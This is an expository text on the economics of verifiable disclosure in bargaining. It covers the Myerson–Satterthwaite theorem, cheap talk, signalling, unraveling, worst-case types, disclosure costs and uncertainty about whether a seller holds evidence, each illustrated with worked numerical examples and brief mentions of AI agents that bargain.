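# Verifiable disclosure and hard evidence in bargaining

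## Private information, cheap talk and hard evidence

Verifiable disclosure means sharing private information in a form the other side can check. Economists have studied it since about 1980, mostly in markets where a seller knows more than a buyer about the thing on sale. The same problem occurs in hiring, insurance, lawsuits and disputes between states. One party knows something relevant to the deal that the other doesn't, and that alone can make the deal fail.

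A woman owns a piano that is worth 40 to her and would be worth 60 to a man who wants to buy it. Any price between 40 and 60 would leave both better off, but neither knows the other's figure, only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. They agree that each will write down a price and that, if his is higher than hers, he will buy the piano at the midpoint. She has reason to write more than 40, since a higher number gets her a better price whenever the sale still goes through, and he likewise has reason to write less than 60. If both choose their prices as well as possible, she writes about 52 and he writes about 48, so the piano isn't sold.

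### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

Game theorists call what a party privately knows its *type*. Here the seller's type is 40 and the buyer's is 60. In other bargains, the type might be the quality of a car, the cost of a project or the strength of an army. The other side's *prior belief* is what it thinks about the type before anyone has said or done anything. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each party and covering every type that party might have, in which no party could do better by changing its plan while the others keep theirs. The two numbers on the slips come from an equilibrium in which the seller writes two thirds of her value plus 25 and the buyer writes two thirds of his value plus about 8.

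Once people can send messages, an equilibrium must also specify what the receiver believes after each one. These beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, so the receiver reweights the types by how likely each was to send that message. Suppose every seller with quality above 60 shows a certificate and all the others stay silent. A buyer who sees no certificate should then conclude that quality lies between 0 and 60, and lower his estimate of average quality. Beliefs must also be consistent with the evidence, so a buyer who has seen proof that quality is at least 50 must put zero probability on a quality of 30.

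### What private information costs

We need a few definitions to say how much trade this kind of ignorance prevents. An outcome is *ex post efficient* if, given everyone's true types, no change could help one party without harming another. In a sale, this means the good ends up with whoever values it more. An arrangement is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by acting as another type, and *individually rational* if every participant, knowing their own type, expects to do at least as well by taking part as by refusing.

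Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a buyer and a seller whose values are independent. Each value can fall anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap. They proved that no incentive compatible and individually rational trading mechanism is ex post efficient in this setting unless an outsider puts in money.

The theorem covers every bargaining procedure, including haggling, sealed offers and mediation, because of an argument called the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any procedure, we can imagine a mediator who asks both parties for their types in confidence and then makes their equilibrium moves for them. If one party wanted to lie to the mediator, that party would also have wanted to move differently in the original game, so the original moves would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to examine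 schemes in which the parties report honestly, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that none of those is efficient.

The piano sale is their worked example, rescaled. With both values uniform on 0 to 100, the possible gains from trade average 16.7 per pair, including pairs with nothing to gain. The best possible procedure trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, and it captures 14.1 on average. The slips-of-paper method also yields 14.1, so no other method could have given the pair with the piano a higher average gain.

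Half of all pairs could gain by trading, but only 28 percent do trade, so about 44 percent of the worthwhile deals are lost. The lost deals account for only about 16 percent of the possible gains, or 2.6 out of 16.7, because they are the ones where the gap between the values is small. An outsider who wanted every worthwhile sale to happen would have to contribute at least 16.7 per pair, as much as the whole average gain from trade.

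The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with even odds, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a trader's valuation of the good does not depend on the trader's wealth, and found that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. The result also assumes that a seller whose value is 40 can always behave like one whose value is 52 without being detected. This assumption matters more here because proof of the seller's value would remove that option.

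### Why the parties cannot simply ask

The piano's owner and her buyer can't solve their bargaining problem by telling each other their limits without proof. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated war as a bargaining failure and asked why rational parties fight when both lose something by fighting.

In Fearon's illustration, two states dispute $100. They can split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each side (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each side is certain it would win, each values the war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They cannot both be right, and if they pooled what they knew about their armies, they would find a split that both prefer to fighting. A full explanation must therefore include both the lack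 of information and, in Fearon's words, "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure".

His answer is that the parties have reasons to misrepresent what they know. If a state demanded less from any rival that announced it was ready to fight, every rival would make the announcement, including the timid ones, and the state would learn nothing from it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders knew that Russia would have said the same thing if it were bluffing, and their state secretary had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Even a state that could prove its strength might choose to hide it if revealing it would help the other side prepare.

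The two main mechanisms in Fearon's account are private information and the commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to keep the deal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws the same distinction for artificial agents, and describes a game whose players know everything relevant but still fail to cooperate because neither can commit to cooperating. Better evidence about the players' types would not help them cooperate in that game.

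### Talk, signals and proof

Fearon's announcements are *cheap talk*, claims that anyone can make freely, whether or not they are true. Cheap talk can still convey information when the speaker's and listener's interests align. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a company, Rayco, with one demanding job and one undemanding job, and an applicant, Sally, who alone knows whether her ability is high or low. If a high-ability Sally would be bored in the undemanding job and a low-ability Sally would be miserable in the demanding one, Rayco can ask about her ability and believe her answer.

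If the demanding job instead pays enough that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim. Rayco will keep its fifty-fifty prior and, with the payoffs in the example, give her the undemanding job. If her ability is in fact high, both get zero, whereas the demanding job would have been worth 2 to her and 1 to Rayco.

In intermediate cases, a speaker wants to exaggerate only a little, and vague claims stay partly believable. Haggling over a price is usually closer to the case where talk isn't believable, since a seller nearly always wants the buyer to think the lowest price she would accept is higher than it is. But people are more honest than this reasoning predicts. Farrell and Rabin report an experiment in which bargainers who could talk to each other achieved more gains than the Myerson–Satterthwaite bound allows,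 and they interpret this as evidence that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

A *costly signal* can succeed where talk fails if it costs more for those who would be lying. The classic example is education, in Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. Suppose the employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.2 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who gets 1.2 units ends up with 2 minus 0.6, or 1.4, which is more than the 1 he would get without studying. A less productive worker who did the same would end up with only 0.8, so he does not study. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is therefore correct. Any threshold between 1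 and 2 would also work.

Signalling works, but it wastes money. Education in this example teaches nothing the employer can use, so the 0.6 spent on it is a pure loss. If half the workers are productive, an employer who saw no signals would pay everybody 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with when signalling is possible. Signalling between states can be far more wasteful. Mobilising troops shows resolve because a state that did not mean to fight would be afraid to do it, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

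*Hard evidence* is a message that only parties for whom it is true can send. A worker who shows a new employer her current payslip is using hard evidence. She can withhold the payslip, but she cannot make it show a higher salary. She does not have to waste anything to be believed, and the employer does not have to trust her. Real documents fall short of this ideal to varying degrees. *Module 4*, Jiang's lecture slides on company disclosure, puts reports that a manager can falsify at some cost in a separate category, and much of what businesses accept as proof belongs there.

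Hard evidence interests researchers on cooperation between AI agents because software may be able to prove things that people cannot, such as which program is making an offer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) raises the possibility that artificial agents will have new ways to overcome private information. People have already begun to delegate bargaining, and *Who Should Know What?* (2026) mentions a case in which about seventy people let Claude agents bargain for them. In the study itself, AI agents trade single goods and several resources at once. They face a dilemma because sharing exact values could help them find a better trade but could also invite demands that prevent any agreement.

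### Evidence, formally, and a running example

In the standard model of evidence, a sender whose true type is *t* may send any set of types that contains *t*, and no other set. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, interpret a message *m* as the statement "my type is in *m*", which has to be true.

A seller whose quality is 70, on a scale from 0 to 100, can therefore prove that it is exactly 70, that it lies between 60 and 80, or that it is at least 50. She can also send the whole range from 0 to 100, which rules nothing out and amounts to silence. She cannot send "at least 80", because a message can be vague but must be true.

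In an equilibrium of this game, each type of seller sends the available message that is best for her, and the buyer responds as well as he can given his beliefs after seeing it. Bayes' rule determines those beliefs after any message that some type was expected to send. It does not apply after a message that no type was expected to send, and the buyer may then believe anything consistent with the evidence. If he unexpectedly sees proof of "at least 50", he may believe that quality is 90, or assume the worst and believe that it is exactly 50, but he cannot believe that it is 49.

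In the simplest case, a seller knows the quality of her good, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. She has no use for the good and wants the highest price. The buyer pays a price equal to the average quality he expects, because rival buyers would outbid him if he offered less. Jiang uses the same set-up for a manager selling a firm. Economists call such situations persuasion games, which are the subject of *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008).

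If the seller can prove nothing, the price is 50 whatever the quality. The sale always goes through, and private information affects only who gains from it. But suppose keeping the good is worth 80 percent of its quality to the seller. At a price of 50, sellers with quality above 62.5 would rather keep theirs, which lowers the average quality on offer to about 31. At a price of 31, sellers with quality above 39 also drop out, and so on until nothing sells, although every sale could have left both sides better off. George Akerlof described this kind of collapse in 1970, using used cars as his example.

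Now suppose the seller has hard evidence of her quality that she can disclose for free, and the buyer knows she has it. In the simple version, where she has no use for the good, a seller of quality 90 gets 50 if she stays silent and 90 if she proves her quality, so she will prove it. This lowers the average quality of the sellers who remain silent, which begins the unraveling.

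## How unraveling works

If buyers first pay 50 for a good that comes without proof, every seller with quality above 50 discloses, and the goods still sold without proof are worth only 25 on average. Once the price falls to 25, sellers with quality between 25 and 50 also prefer to disclose. The price without proof then falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after ten rounds it is below 0.05. Economists call this process *unraveling*. The price keeps falling toward 0, so every seller eventually discloses, except perhaps the one with quality 0, who gets the same price either way.

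A buyer who can follow this reasoning goes straight to its conclusion, so the rounds need not actually happen. Jiang finds the end point directly. All silent sellers get the same price, so everyone whose quality exceeds that price discloses, and the silent sellers are those below some cut-off, called the *disclosure threshold*. The seller at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the price of silence equals her own quality. But that price is also the average quality of everyone at or below the threshold. Her quality can equal that average only if nobody is below her, so the threshold is 0. This holds for any smooth distribution of quality, not just the uniform one.

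When the seller has no use for the good, disclosure only moves money from sellers of low-quality goods to sellers of high-quality ones. It matters much more when the seller values the good at 80 percent of its quality, the case in which nothing sold without proof. A seller with a good of quality 90 can now get 90 for it by proving its quality, though it is worth only 72 to her. Every other seller whose good has any value also gains by selling, so they all sell, and the parties recover the whole gain from trade, which averages 10 per good.

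### Why no pool survives

Sellers can also be vague, for example by proving only a minimum quality. A *pool* is a set of types that send the same message, so the buyer cannot tell them apart. Suppose sellers of quality 40, 60 and 80, in equal numbers, all prove only that their quality is at least 40. The buyer pays the average, 60. The seller of quality 80 could prove her exact quality and get 80, so she leaves the pool. Any pool that contains different qualities has a member above its average who wants to leave. So in equilibrium each pool contains a single type, and the buyer learns each seller's quality.

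Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives another version of the proof. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. Whatever the data show, the salesman's report must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would, since otherwise the salesman would have reported the full data. But a buyer who follows Bayes' rule cannot overestimate quality on average. Since his estimate is never too low and is right on average, it is never too high.

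Both proofs need a buyer who responds to evidence. Milgrom points out that if the buyer decides to ignore every report, the salesman may as well report nothing, and neither can gain by changing his plan alone. Milgrom excludes this case by requiring the buyer to act in his own interest after every report, including unexpected ones.

Full disclosure is itself an equilibrium if the buyer holds a *sceptical belief*, meaning he assumes that a withheld fact is the one worst for the party withholding it. If the seller says "at least 50", he then assumes the quality is exactly 50. A seller of quality 70 would get 50 for that message and 70 for "at least 70", and no true message would get her more.

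### Where the argument came from

Viscusi (1978) added quality certification to Akerlof's market. The best sellers certify first, and the next best follow so that buyers won't mistake them for the rest. Grossman and Hart (1980), writing about company law and takeover bids, argued that if the law punishes lies and disclosure is free, it doesn't also need to require disclosure, because investors will treat silence as bad news.

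Grossman (1981) proved the result for a seller who can make verifiable statements about quality, and applied similar reasoning to warranties. If buyers cannot check quality before the sale but defects will show up afterwards, a seller with a good product offers a full warranty, and buyers take anything less as a sign of a poor product.

Milgrom credits his disclosure proof to an earlier draft of Grossman's paper. His own contribution was a general definition of good news, in which one observation is more favourable than another if it leaves the buyer more optimistic about quality whatever he believed beforehand. This definition let him study evidence that is informative about quality but doesn't fully reveal it, such as a test result. Mathis (2008), in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion*, credits Grossman, Grossman and Hart, and Milgrom with the same basic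 theorem, that the receiver learns all the sender's information in every equilibrium if the sender can prove everything relevant and always wants to push the receiver's belief in the same direction.

These papers all rely on a buyer who asks himself why a seller is silent. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered less sophisticated receivers and found that competition between informed parties can take the place of scepticism. Suppose a naive buyer pays 50 whenever he hears nothing. A seller of quality 30 will keep quiet, but a competitor who can prove the quality of her good will do so, because he loses business when the buyer overrates it. If quality is 70, the seller proves it herself, so someone with evidence wants to correct the buyer whether he guesses too high or too low. The competitor's interests must be opposed to the seller's,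 because if both wanted a high price, neither would correct the buyer when quality is 30.

Lipman and Seppi later studied rival senders who can prove only part of what they know. According to Mathis, they showed that the receiver can still learn the truth by believing any claim that no other sender refutes.

### What the argument assumes

Unraveling requires proof to be free, because a seller who would gain less from proof than it costs will stay silent. The buyer must also know that the seller has evidence, since otherwise the seller might be silent for lack of it. Milgrom notes that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he calls an extreme form of verification.

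Unraveling requires the buyer to know which way the seller wants to push his belief. The owner of a company wants a high valuation when she is selling it and a low one when she is paying tax on it. Someone who doesn't know which she is doing can't tell whether missing accounts hide good figures or bad ones.

Unraveling also requires the buyer to be sceptical of sellers who stay silent. If he always pays a silent seller 50, the bottom half of sellers never disclose, and he overpays them by 25 on average. Experiments can test whether real buyers are sceptical enough.

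The evidence must also be precise enough. If the only proof available is a certificate that quality exceeds 60, sellers above 60 show it and get 80, while the rest get 30. A seller of quality 100 cannot distinguish herself from one of quality 61. For full unraveling, each seller only needs to be able to prove that her quality is at least its true level, because a sceptical buyer treats "at least 70" as 70.

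Limits on the buyer's attention have a similar effect to coarse evidence. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman picks the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that the others are no better than the worst one he has seen, but he never learns what they are.

Unraveling can still occur when disclosure contains small errors. Benoît and Dubra (2004), in *Information Revelation in Auctions*, let a bidder disclose an estimate that his rival sees with some random error. If the error is small enough, and the bidder discloses whenever his estimate is below some cut-off, he still discloses everything. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, allows some misreporting by a sender who gathers her information in secret. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender found out.

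Unraveling assumes that the type with the best news gains from being known. Benoît and Dubra describe a sealed-bid auction in which this assumption fails. The good is worth the same amount to two bidders, somewhere between 0 and 100, but only one of them knows the amount. The higher bidder wins and pays his own bid. If the informed bidder discloses nothing, he earns 16.7 on average. If he proves what the good is worth, both bid that amount and he earns nothing. No type gains by disclosing, so every type may stay silent. A bargainer who expects the other side to use his proof to take the whole gain from a deal has the same reason to keep quiet.

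But this silence can easily break down. Suppose winning brings the informed bidder an extra benefit of 1, and both bidders know it. If the good is nearly worthless, he now wants to prove it so that his rival bids almost nothing and he keeps the extra 1. Once bidders with the lowest values disclose, the rival takes silence as a sign of a higher value and bids more. The bidder with the next lowest value then has a reason to disclose too, and the silence unravels from the bottom up. Unraveling can therefore hurt the party that discloses, even though disclosure is voluntary. The informed bidder ends up with a profit of 1, whereas he would have averaged about 17 if he had been unable to prove anything.

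### Worst-case types and cycles

In the running example, every seller wants to look as good as possible. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) gives conditions for full disclosure when several informed parties can show each other evidence before playing a game. In one example, competing firms have secret production costs, and each wants its rivals to believe its costs are low so that they will produce less. The firm with the lowest costs proves them first, and eventually rivals take silence to mean that a firm has the highest possible costs.

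Seidmann and Winter (1997), in *Strategic information transmission with verifiable messages*, dropped the requirement that every type wants to push the receiver in the same direction. In an example from Mathis that fits their conditions, a doctor knows how ill a patient is, and the patient decides how much surgery to authorise. Both want more surgery for worse cases, but the doctor wants less than the patient does when the illness is mild and more when it is severe. She is therefore tempted to make mild cases sound milder and severe cases sound worse. The patient can guard against both by assuming that a vague diagnosis describes the most moderate case consistent with it.

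Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, found a condition that covers all these cases. It uses a diagram of the types a party might have, with an arrow from type *s* to type *t* if a party of type *s* would do better when the others believe she is *t* than when they know she is *s*. The *worst-case type* of a set is a member that no other member wants to pass as, so no arrow reaches it from inside the set. In the running example, all arrows run from lower to higher quality, and the worst-case type of "at least 50" is 50. For the doctor, it is the case closest to the middle.

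Scepticism then means that the receiver attributes any unexpected message to the worst-case type among those who could have sent it, so nobody gains by being vague. This works only if every set of types that could have sent a message has a worst-case type. With finitely many types, every set has one exactly when the arrows never form a cycle, meaning a path that leads back to its starting point. To see why, take a set with no worst-case type. Every member has an arrow coming in from another member, so we can follow arrows backwards until, because the set is finite, we return to a type we have already visited. Conversely, the members of any cycle form a set with no worst-case type.

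Hagenbach and colleagues prove that, when there are no cycles, a fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if each type has a message of its own that proves it belongs to some set in which it is the worst case. The "at least" statements in the running example meet this requirement.

Two types are enough to make a cycle if each would rather pass as the other than be known. Suppose the average is 50, and people want to appear on the opposite side of it. Someone at 60 would rather pass as 40 than be known, and the reverse is true for someone at 40. A listener who hears "40 or 60" then has no safe assumption, because the person at 60 gains by being vague if the listener assumes 40, and the person at 40 gains if the listener assumes 60. There is no such cycle if people only want to seem somewhat closer to the average, with the person at 60 hoping to pass as 55 and the person at 40 as 45,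 because neither wants to pass as the other.

Hidden motives can produce the same problem. In an example from Hagenbach and colleagues, an adviser has evidence for either policy A or policy B and privately prefers one of them. An adviser who wants A but has evidence for B and one who wants B but has evidence for A would each like to be mistaken for the other, because the decision-maker would then choose the policy that adviser wants. If the adviser says nothing, the decision-maker can't tell which policy the missing evidence supports.

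The decision-maker may still get the truth if he can respond to silence by adopting neither policy. This threat is credible only if he likes adopting neither at least as much as choosing one at random, and it works only if the adviser prefers even the policy she dislikes to neither. A cycle therefore makes full disclosure harder to sustain but does not always rule it out.

The no-cycle condition also applies to groups. Hagenbach and colleagues consider a committee whose members can show each other evidence before voting on a proposal. If the members' evidence is independent, and evidence that makes one member keener on the proposal never makes another less keen, there are no cycles under any voting rule. The members can then reveal everything before the vote, even if they disagree about how much evidence the proposal needs.

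### When the receiver has few choices

Under these conditions, full disclosure is an equilibrium, but there may be others. The proof that no pool survives assumes that the buyer pays a little more for slightly better evidence. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025), receivers must choose from a short list of actions, and pools can survive.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example that fits the running case with small changes. Suppose the price is fixed at 75, and the buyer buys if he expects quality to be at least 75. Under full disclosure, a quarter of the sellers make a sale. Now suppose that every seller above 50 proves "at least 50" and nothing more. Average quality in this pool is 75, so the buyer buys. A seller of quality 100 has no reason to prove her exact quality, because she already has the sale and the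 price can't rise. A seller of quality 40 can't prove "at least 50". The pool therefore doesn't unravel, and half of the sellers make a sale.

The buyer is worse off than under full disclosure, where he would gain 12.5 on an average purchase. Now he gains nothing on average and sometimes pays 75 for a good worth 50. But the pool produces more trade. Goods with quality between 50 and 75 have some value to the buyer and none to the sellers, so selling them is efficient, but at this fixed price they would go unsold under full disclosure.

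Titova and Zhang give a general test for such arrangements. An outcome that assigns each type a single action by the receiver can occur in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, no type would do better by proving exactly what it is. Second, the receiver would choose each assigned action if he knew only that the type was one of those assigned that action.

The pools that pass this test can combine high and low types while leaving out those in between. Shishkin and colleagues study a buyer who chooses among nothing, a product, and the product with an add-on. He wants the product if he expects quality of at least 50 and the add-on as well if he expects at least 75. The seller earns twice as much from the bundle as from the product alone. In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, types above about 69 send the same message as types between 25 and about 31. The high types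 keep the pool's expected quality at 75 or more, so the buyer buys the bundle. The seller's average profit is 50 percent higher than under full disclosure.

Pools are harder to sustain when there are only a few types. Titova and Zhang use the well-known example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Thirty percent of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor could commit in advance to a rule for producing evidence, he could get every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones convicted, for a conviction rate of 60 percent. Without that commitment, a prosecutor who knows the defendant is innocent would always send the convicting message. The judge would then see it for every defendant and stop convicting. In equilibrium, only the guilty 30 percent are convicted.

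When the receiver has only two actions and there is a continuous range of types, by contrast, a seller can do as well by withholding evidence as she could by committing to a disclosure rule in advance. This case matters for bargaining because someone who receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer can only accept or refuse it. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in these games, and the best one for the receiver. But the same game can also have an equilibrium in which the seller withholds as much as she profitably can, and others in between. The seller's ability to prove what she knows does not determine which equilibrium the parties will play.

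## Why silence survives: disclosure costs and doubt about evidence

In the running example, proof was free and the buyer knew that the seller had it. If either assumption fails, some sellers stay silent in equilibrium, even though the buyer draws every inference he can from their silence.

### When proof costs money

Suppose proving quality costs the seller 10, whatever the quality is. A seller of quality 5 won't pay 10 to get a price of 5, but a seller of quality 15 stays silent too.

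As before, the sellers who disclose are those above some threshold *t*, where proof and silence pay the same. Proof leaves the seller at the threshold with *t* minus the cost *c*, and silence gets her the average quality of the silent sellers, so

*t* − *c* = E[*x* | *x* below *t*],

where *x* is quality and the right-hand side is its average among sellers below *t*. In the running example that average is *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*. A cost of 10 therefore silences everyone below 20, and the buyer pays 10 for a good that comes without proof. The seller of quality 15 gets 10 by staying silent and would be left with 5 if she paid for proof.

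Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, derives that for any continuous distribution of quality, nobody discloses if the cost of disclosure is at least as large as the gap between the best quality and the average. In the running example the gap is 50, so a seller of quality 100 who paid 50 for proof would net 50, the same as she could get by staying silent.

Some markets have more than one equilibrium. Suppose a third of goods are worth 0, the rest are worth 60, and proof costs 30. If buyers expect sellers of the valuable goods to prove their quality, they pay nothing for an unproven good, so those sellers buy proof and are left with 30. If buyers expect silence, they pay the average value of 40, and no seller would spend 30 to raise the price to 60. Every seller prefers the silent equilibrium. Smith shows that when two such equilibria exist, no seller is worse off in the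 one with less disclosure.

Disclosure costs may include the price of producing proof, such as a certifier's fee. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) give the example of a company with evidence that a drug approved for one condition also works for another. It can't advertise this until it has run expensive trials. The trials are a disclosure cost because the company already has the evidence and isn't paying to learn whether the drug works.

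### Proprietary costs

A *proprietary cost* is the harm a party suffers because others use what it discloses. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. A firm that proves to investors that its new product sells well also proves it to competitors, who may copy the product. If a supplier opens its accounts to justify a price to one customer, the next customer may see them too.

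Robert Verrecchia introduced disclosure costs into disclosure theory in 1983. As *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu 2015) presents his model, a manager sees a noisy signal of the firm's value, and disclosing it lowers that value by a fixed amount. The manager therefore discloses only signals above a threshold, which rises with the cost. Zhu suggests that this could help explain why some accounting reports come out late. If the information becomes less useful to competitors over time, the cost and the threshold fall, and the manager discloses worse news. But a manager may also delay bad news in the hope that later good news will offset it.

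This result depends on the cost being fixed. If proof costs 40 percent of the quality proved, the seller at the threshold gets 0.6*t* from proof and *t*/2 from silence. These are equal only when *t* is 0, so unraveling is complete, even though the average seller pays twice as much as before. A fixed cost stops unraveling because it exceeds anything the lowest-quality sellers could gain from proof.

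For a similar reason, harm from competitors need not stop unraveling. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia 2001) studies two firms that choose how much of the same good to make when only one knows what demand will be. In a simple case, the price is 18 minus total output if demand is high and 6 minus total output if it is low, with even odds and no production costs. If the informed firm reveals demand, each firm makes 6 units when demand is high and 2 when it is low, and the informed firm earns 36 when demand is high and 4 when it is low. If it keeps demand secret, its rival makes 4 units either way, and the informed firm earns 49 when demand is high and 1 when it is low. The informed firm therefore earns 25 on average from secrecy and 20 from disclosure, but it earns more by disclosing when demand is low.

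But a manager who wants a high share price today will reveal high demand, because investors will then value the firm at 36 instead of 25. Once investors expect this, they value a silent firm at 4. The firm would do better if it could bind its manager to silence before he learned anything, but without that commitment it discloses everything.

When good news would attract a new competitor, a firm may hide its best news as well as its worst. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer with equilibria in which firms disclose only moderate values.

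### Can there be too much disclosure?

When sellers have no use for the good themselves, disclosure only moves money between them, and whatever they spend on it is lost. With a disclosure cost of 10, four fifths of sellers pay for proof, which costs 8 per good on average. Sellers therefore end up with an average of 42, compared with 50 if they all agreed never to disclose. But at a price of 50, every seller whose good is worth more than 60 would break that agreement.

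Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that free markets produce more disclosure than is socially optimal and that the government should subsidise sales without disclosure. He found no support for making disclosure mandatory. In the running example, every seller would stay silent if the government paid a subsidy of 40 on each unproven sale. A silent seller would get 50 from the buyer and 40 from the government, for a total of 90, which is what a seller of quality 100 could get after paying for proof. The subsidy is only a transfer, so society saves the 8 that would otherwise be spent on proof.

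Jovanovic reached the same conclusion for information that has social value. Suppose keeping the good is again worth 80 percent of its quality to the seller, so that nothing sells without proof. If proof costs 10, sellers with quality above 50 buy it and sell, and the average gain from trade after costs is 2.5. The subsidy of 40 would do better, because every seller would sell without proof and the parties would recover the full gain of 10.

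In a real market, though, such a subsidy would also pay people to produce worthless goods. Jovanovic warned that his results seem to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, points out that early models assume that each consumer wants one unit and that all consumers value it alike, so disclosure cannot change the quantity sold. In his own model, the buyer purchases more when she thinks quality is higher. The seller ignores what the buyer gains from knowing the quality, which might lead to too little disclosure.

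If all qualities are equally likely and all are worth buying, Celik still finds that the seller discloses too much. Suppose the most a buyer would pay for a first unit rises from 1 for the worst quality to 2 for the best, each further unit is worth 1 less to her, and disclosure costs 0.05. If quality is measured from 0 to 100, his formulas imply that the seller discloses any quality above 18, while it would be socially best to disclose only above 73. But the seller can disclose too little if some goods are too poor for anyone to want, or if low quality is much more common than high quality. Silence then makes the buyer so pessimistic that she buys little or nothing, even when the good is worth having.

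### When the buyer doubts that there is evidence

Managers often keep quiet even about information that competitors have no use for. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, sought to explain this, using earnings forecasts as an example. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has the information. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this idea further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*.

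Suppose a seller has free evidence of her quality with probability *q*, and otherwise knows no more than the buyer does. A seller without evidence cannot prove that she has none. If a seller discloses nothing, the buyer therefore can't tell whether she has no evidence or is withholding bad news, so sellers with bad news can pass as uninformed.

To find the threshold, it is easiest to measure quality from 0 to 1. Uninformed sellers make up 1 − *q* of the total, and their average quality is 1/2. Informed sellers below the threshold make up *qt*, and their average quality is *t*/2. The buyer pays a silent seller the average of the two groups, weighted by size. At the threshold, that price equals the seller's own quality:

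*t* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qt*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qt*].

Multiplying out gives *qt*² + 2(1 − *q*)*t* − (1 − *q*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = (√(1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)) / *q*.

If *q* is 0.75, *t* is one third. Out of every 100 sellers, 25 have no evidence, and on the original scale their goods are worth 50 on average. Another 25 have evidence that their quality is below 33.3, and their goods are worth 16.7 on average. The buyer cannot tell these 50 sellers apart, so he pays each 33.3.

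As *q* approaches 1, the threshold falls slowly to 0, and unraveling is complete in the limit. The share of sellers who stay silent is √(1 − *q*), so if 1% of sellers lack evidence, 10% stay silent.

| Sellers with evidence | Disclosure threshold (0 to 100) | Sellers who stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 71% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 32% |
| 99% | 9 | 10% |

This game has only one equilibrium, and Smith notes that silent sellers receive the lowest price in it that any disclosure policy could produce. If informed sellers hid fewer bad results, the silent group would contain fewer bad goods. If they hid more results, they would add goods better than the group's average. Either change would raise the price, so the buyer has no grounds for being more sceptical.

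Bad news from another source can lead a seller to disclose evidence she had withheld. Suppose three quarters of sellers have evidence, and a seller of quality 30 stays silent because buyers pay silent sellers 33.3. If buyers then learn from another source that her quality is at most 40, they will pay her only 13.3 if she stays silent, so she proves that her quality is 30. Jung and Kwon observe that a manager who reveals in this way that things are less bad than investors feared also reveals that he had been withholding information.

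When the seller has no use for the good, only uninformed sellers lose from this concealment, because they get 33.3 for goods worth 50 on average. When the seller values the good at 80 percent of its quality, concealment can also prevent trade. An uninformed seller then expects her good to be worth 40 to her, so she won't sell at 33.3. That leaves only silent sellers who are hiding bad news, and the price of a good sold without disclosure unravels to 0. All the informed sellers disclose and sell, while the uninformed quarter of sellers keep their goods.

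If only half of sellers had evidence, buyers would pay 41.4 for a good whose seller stayed silent. Uninformed sellers would accept that price, and every good could sell. In this market, trade can fall as more sellers become able to prove their quality, because buyers find it harder to believe that a silent seller is uninformed.

### Telling costs from doubt

A buyer may not know which obstacle keeps a seller silent, but the two have different effects. If proof costs 10, the seller at the threshold has a good worth 20 and gets 10 for it, so she is underpaid and would disclose if proof were cheaper. If three quarters of sellers have free evidence, the seller at the threshold has a good worth 33.3 and gets exactly that, while every seller with evidence below her is overpaid.

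Uncertainty about quality also affects the share of sellers who stay silent differently under disclosure costs than under doubt about evidence. If quality ranged from 0 to 200, a cost of 10 would still silence only sellers below 20, who would now be a tenth of all sellers instead of a fifth. With doubt about evidence, the threshold would double along with the range, so the same share would stay silent. Smith proves a similar result for normally distributed values, where the chance of disclosure depends on neither the average nor the spread. So if doubt is the obstacle, firms that investors already know to be profitable should be no more likely to disclose than others.

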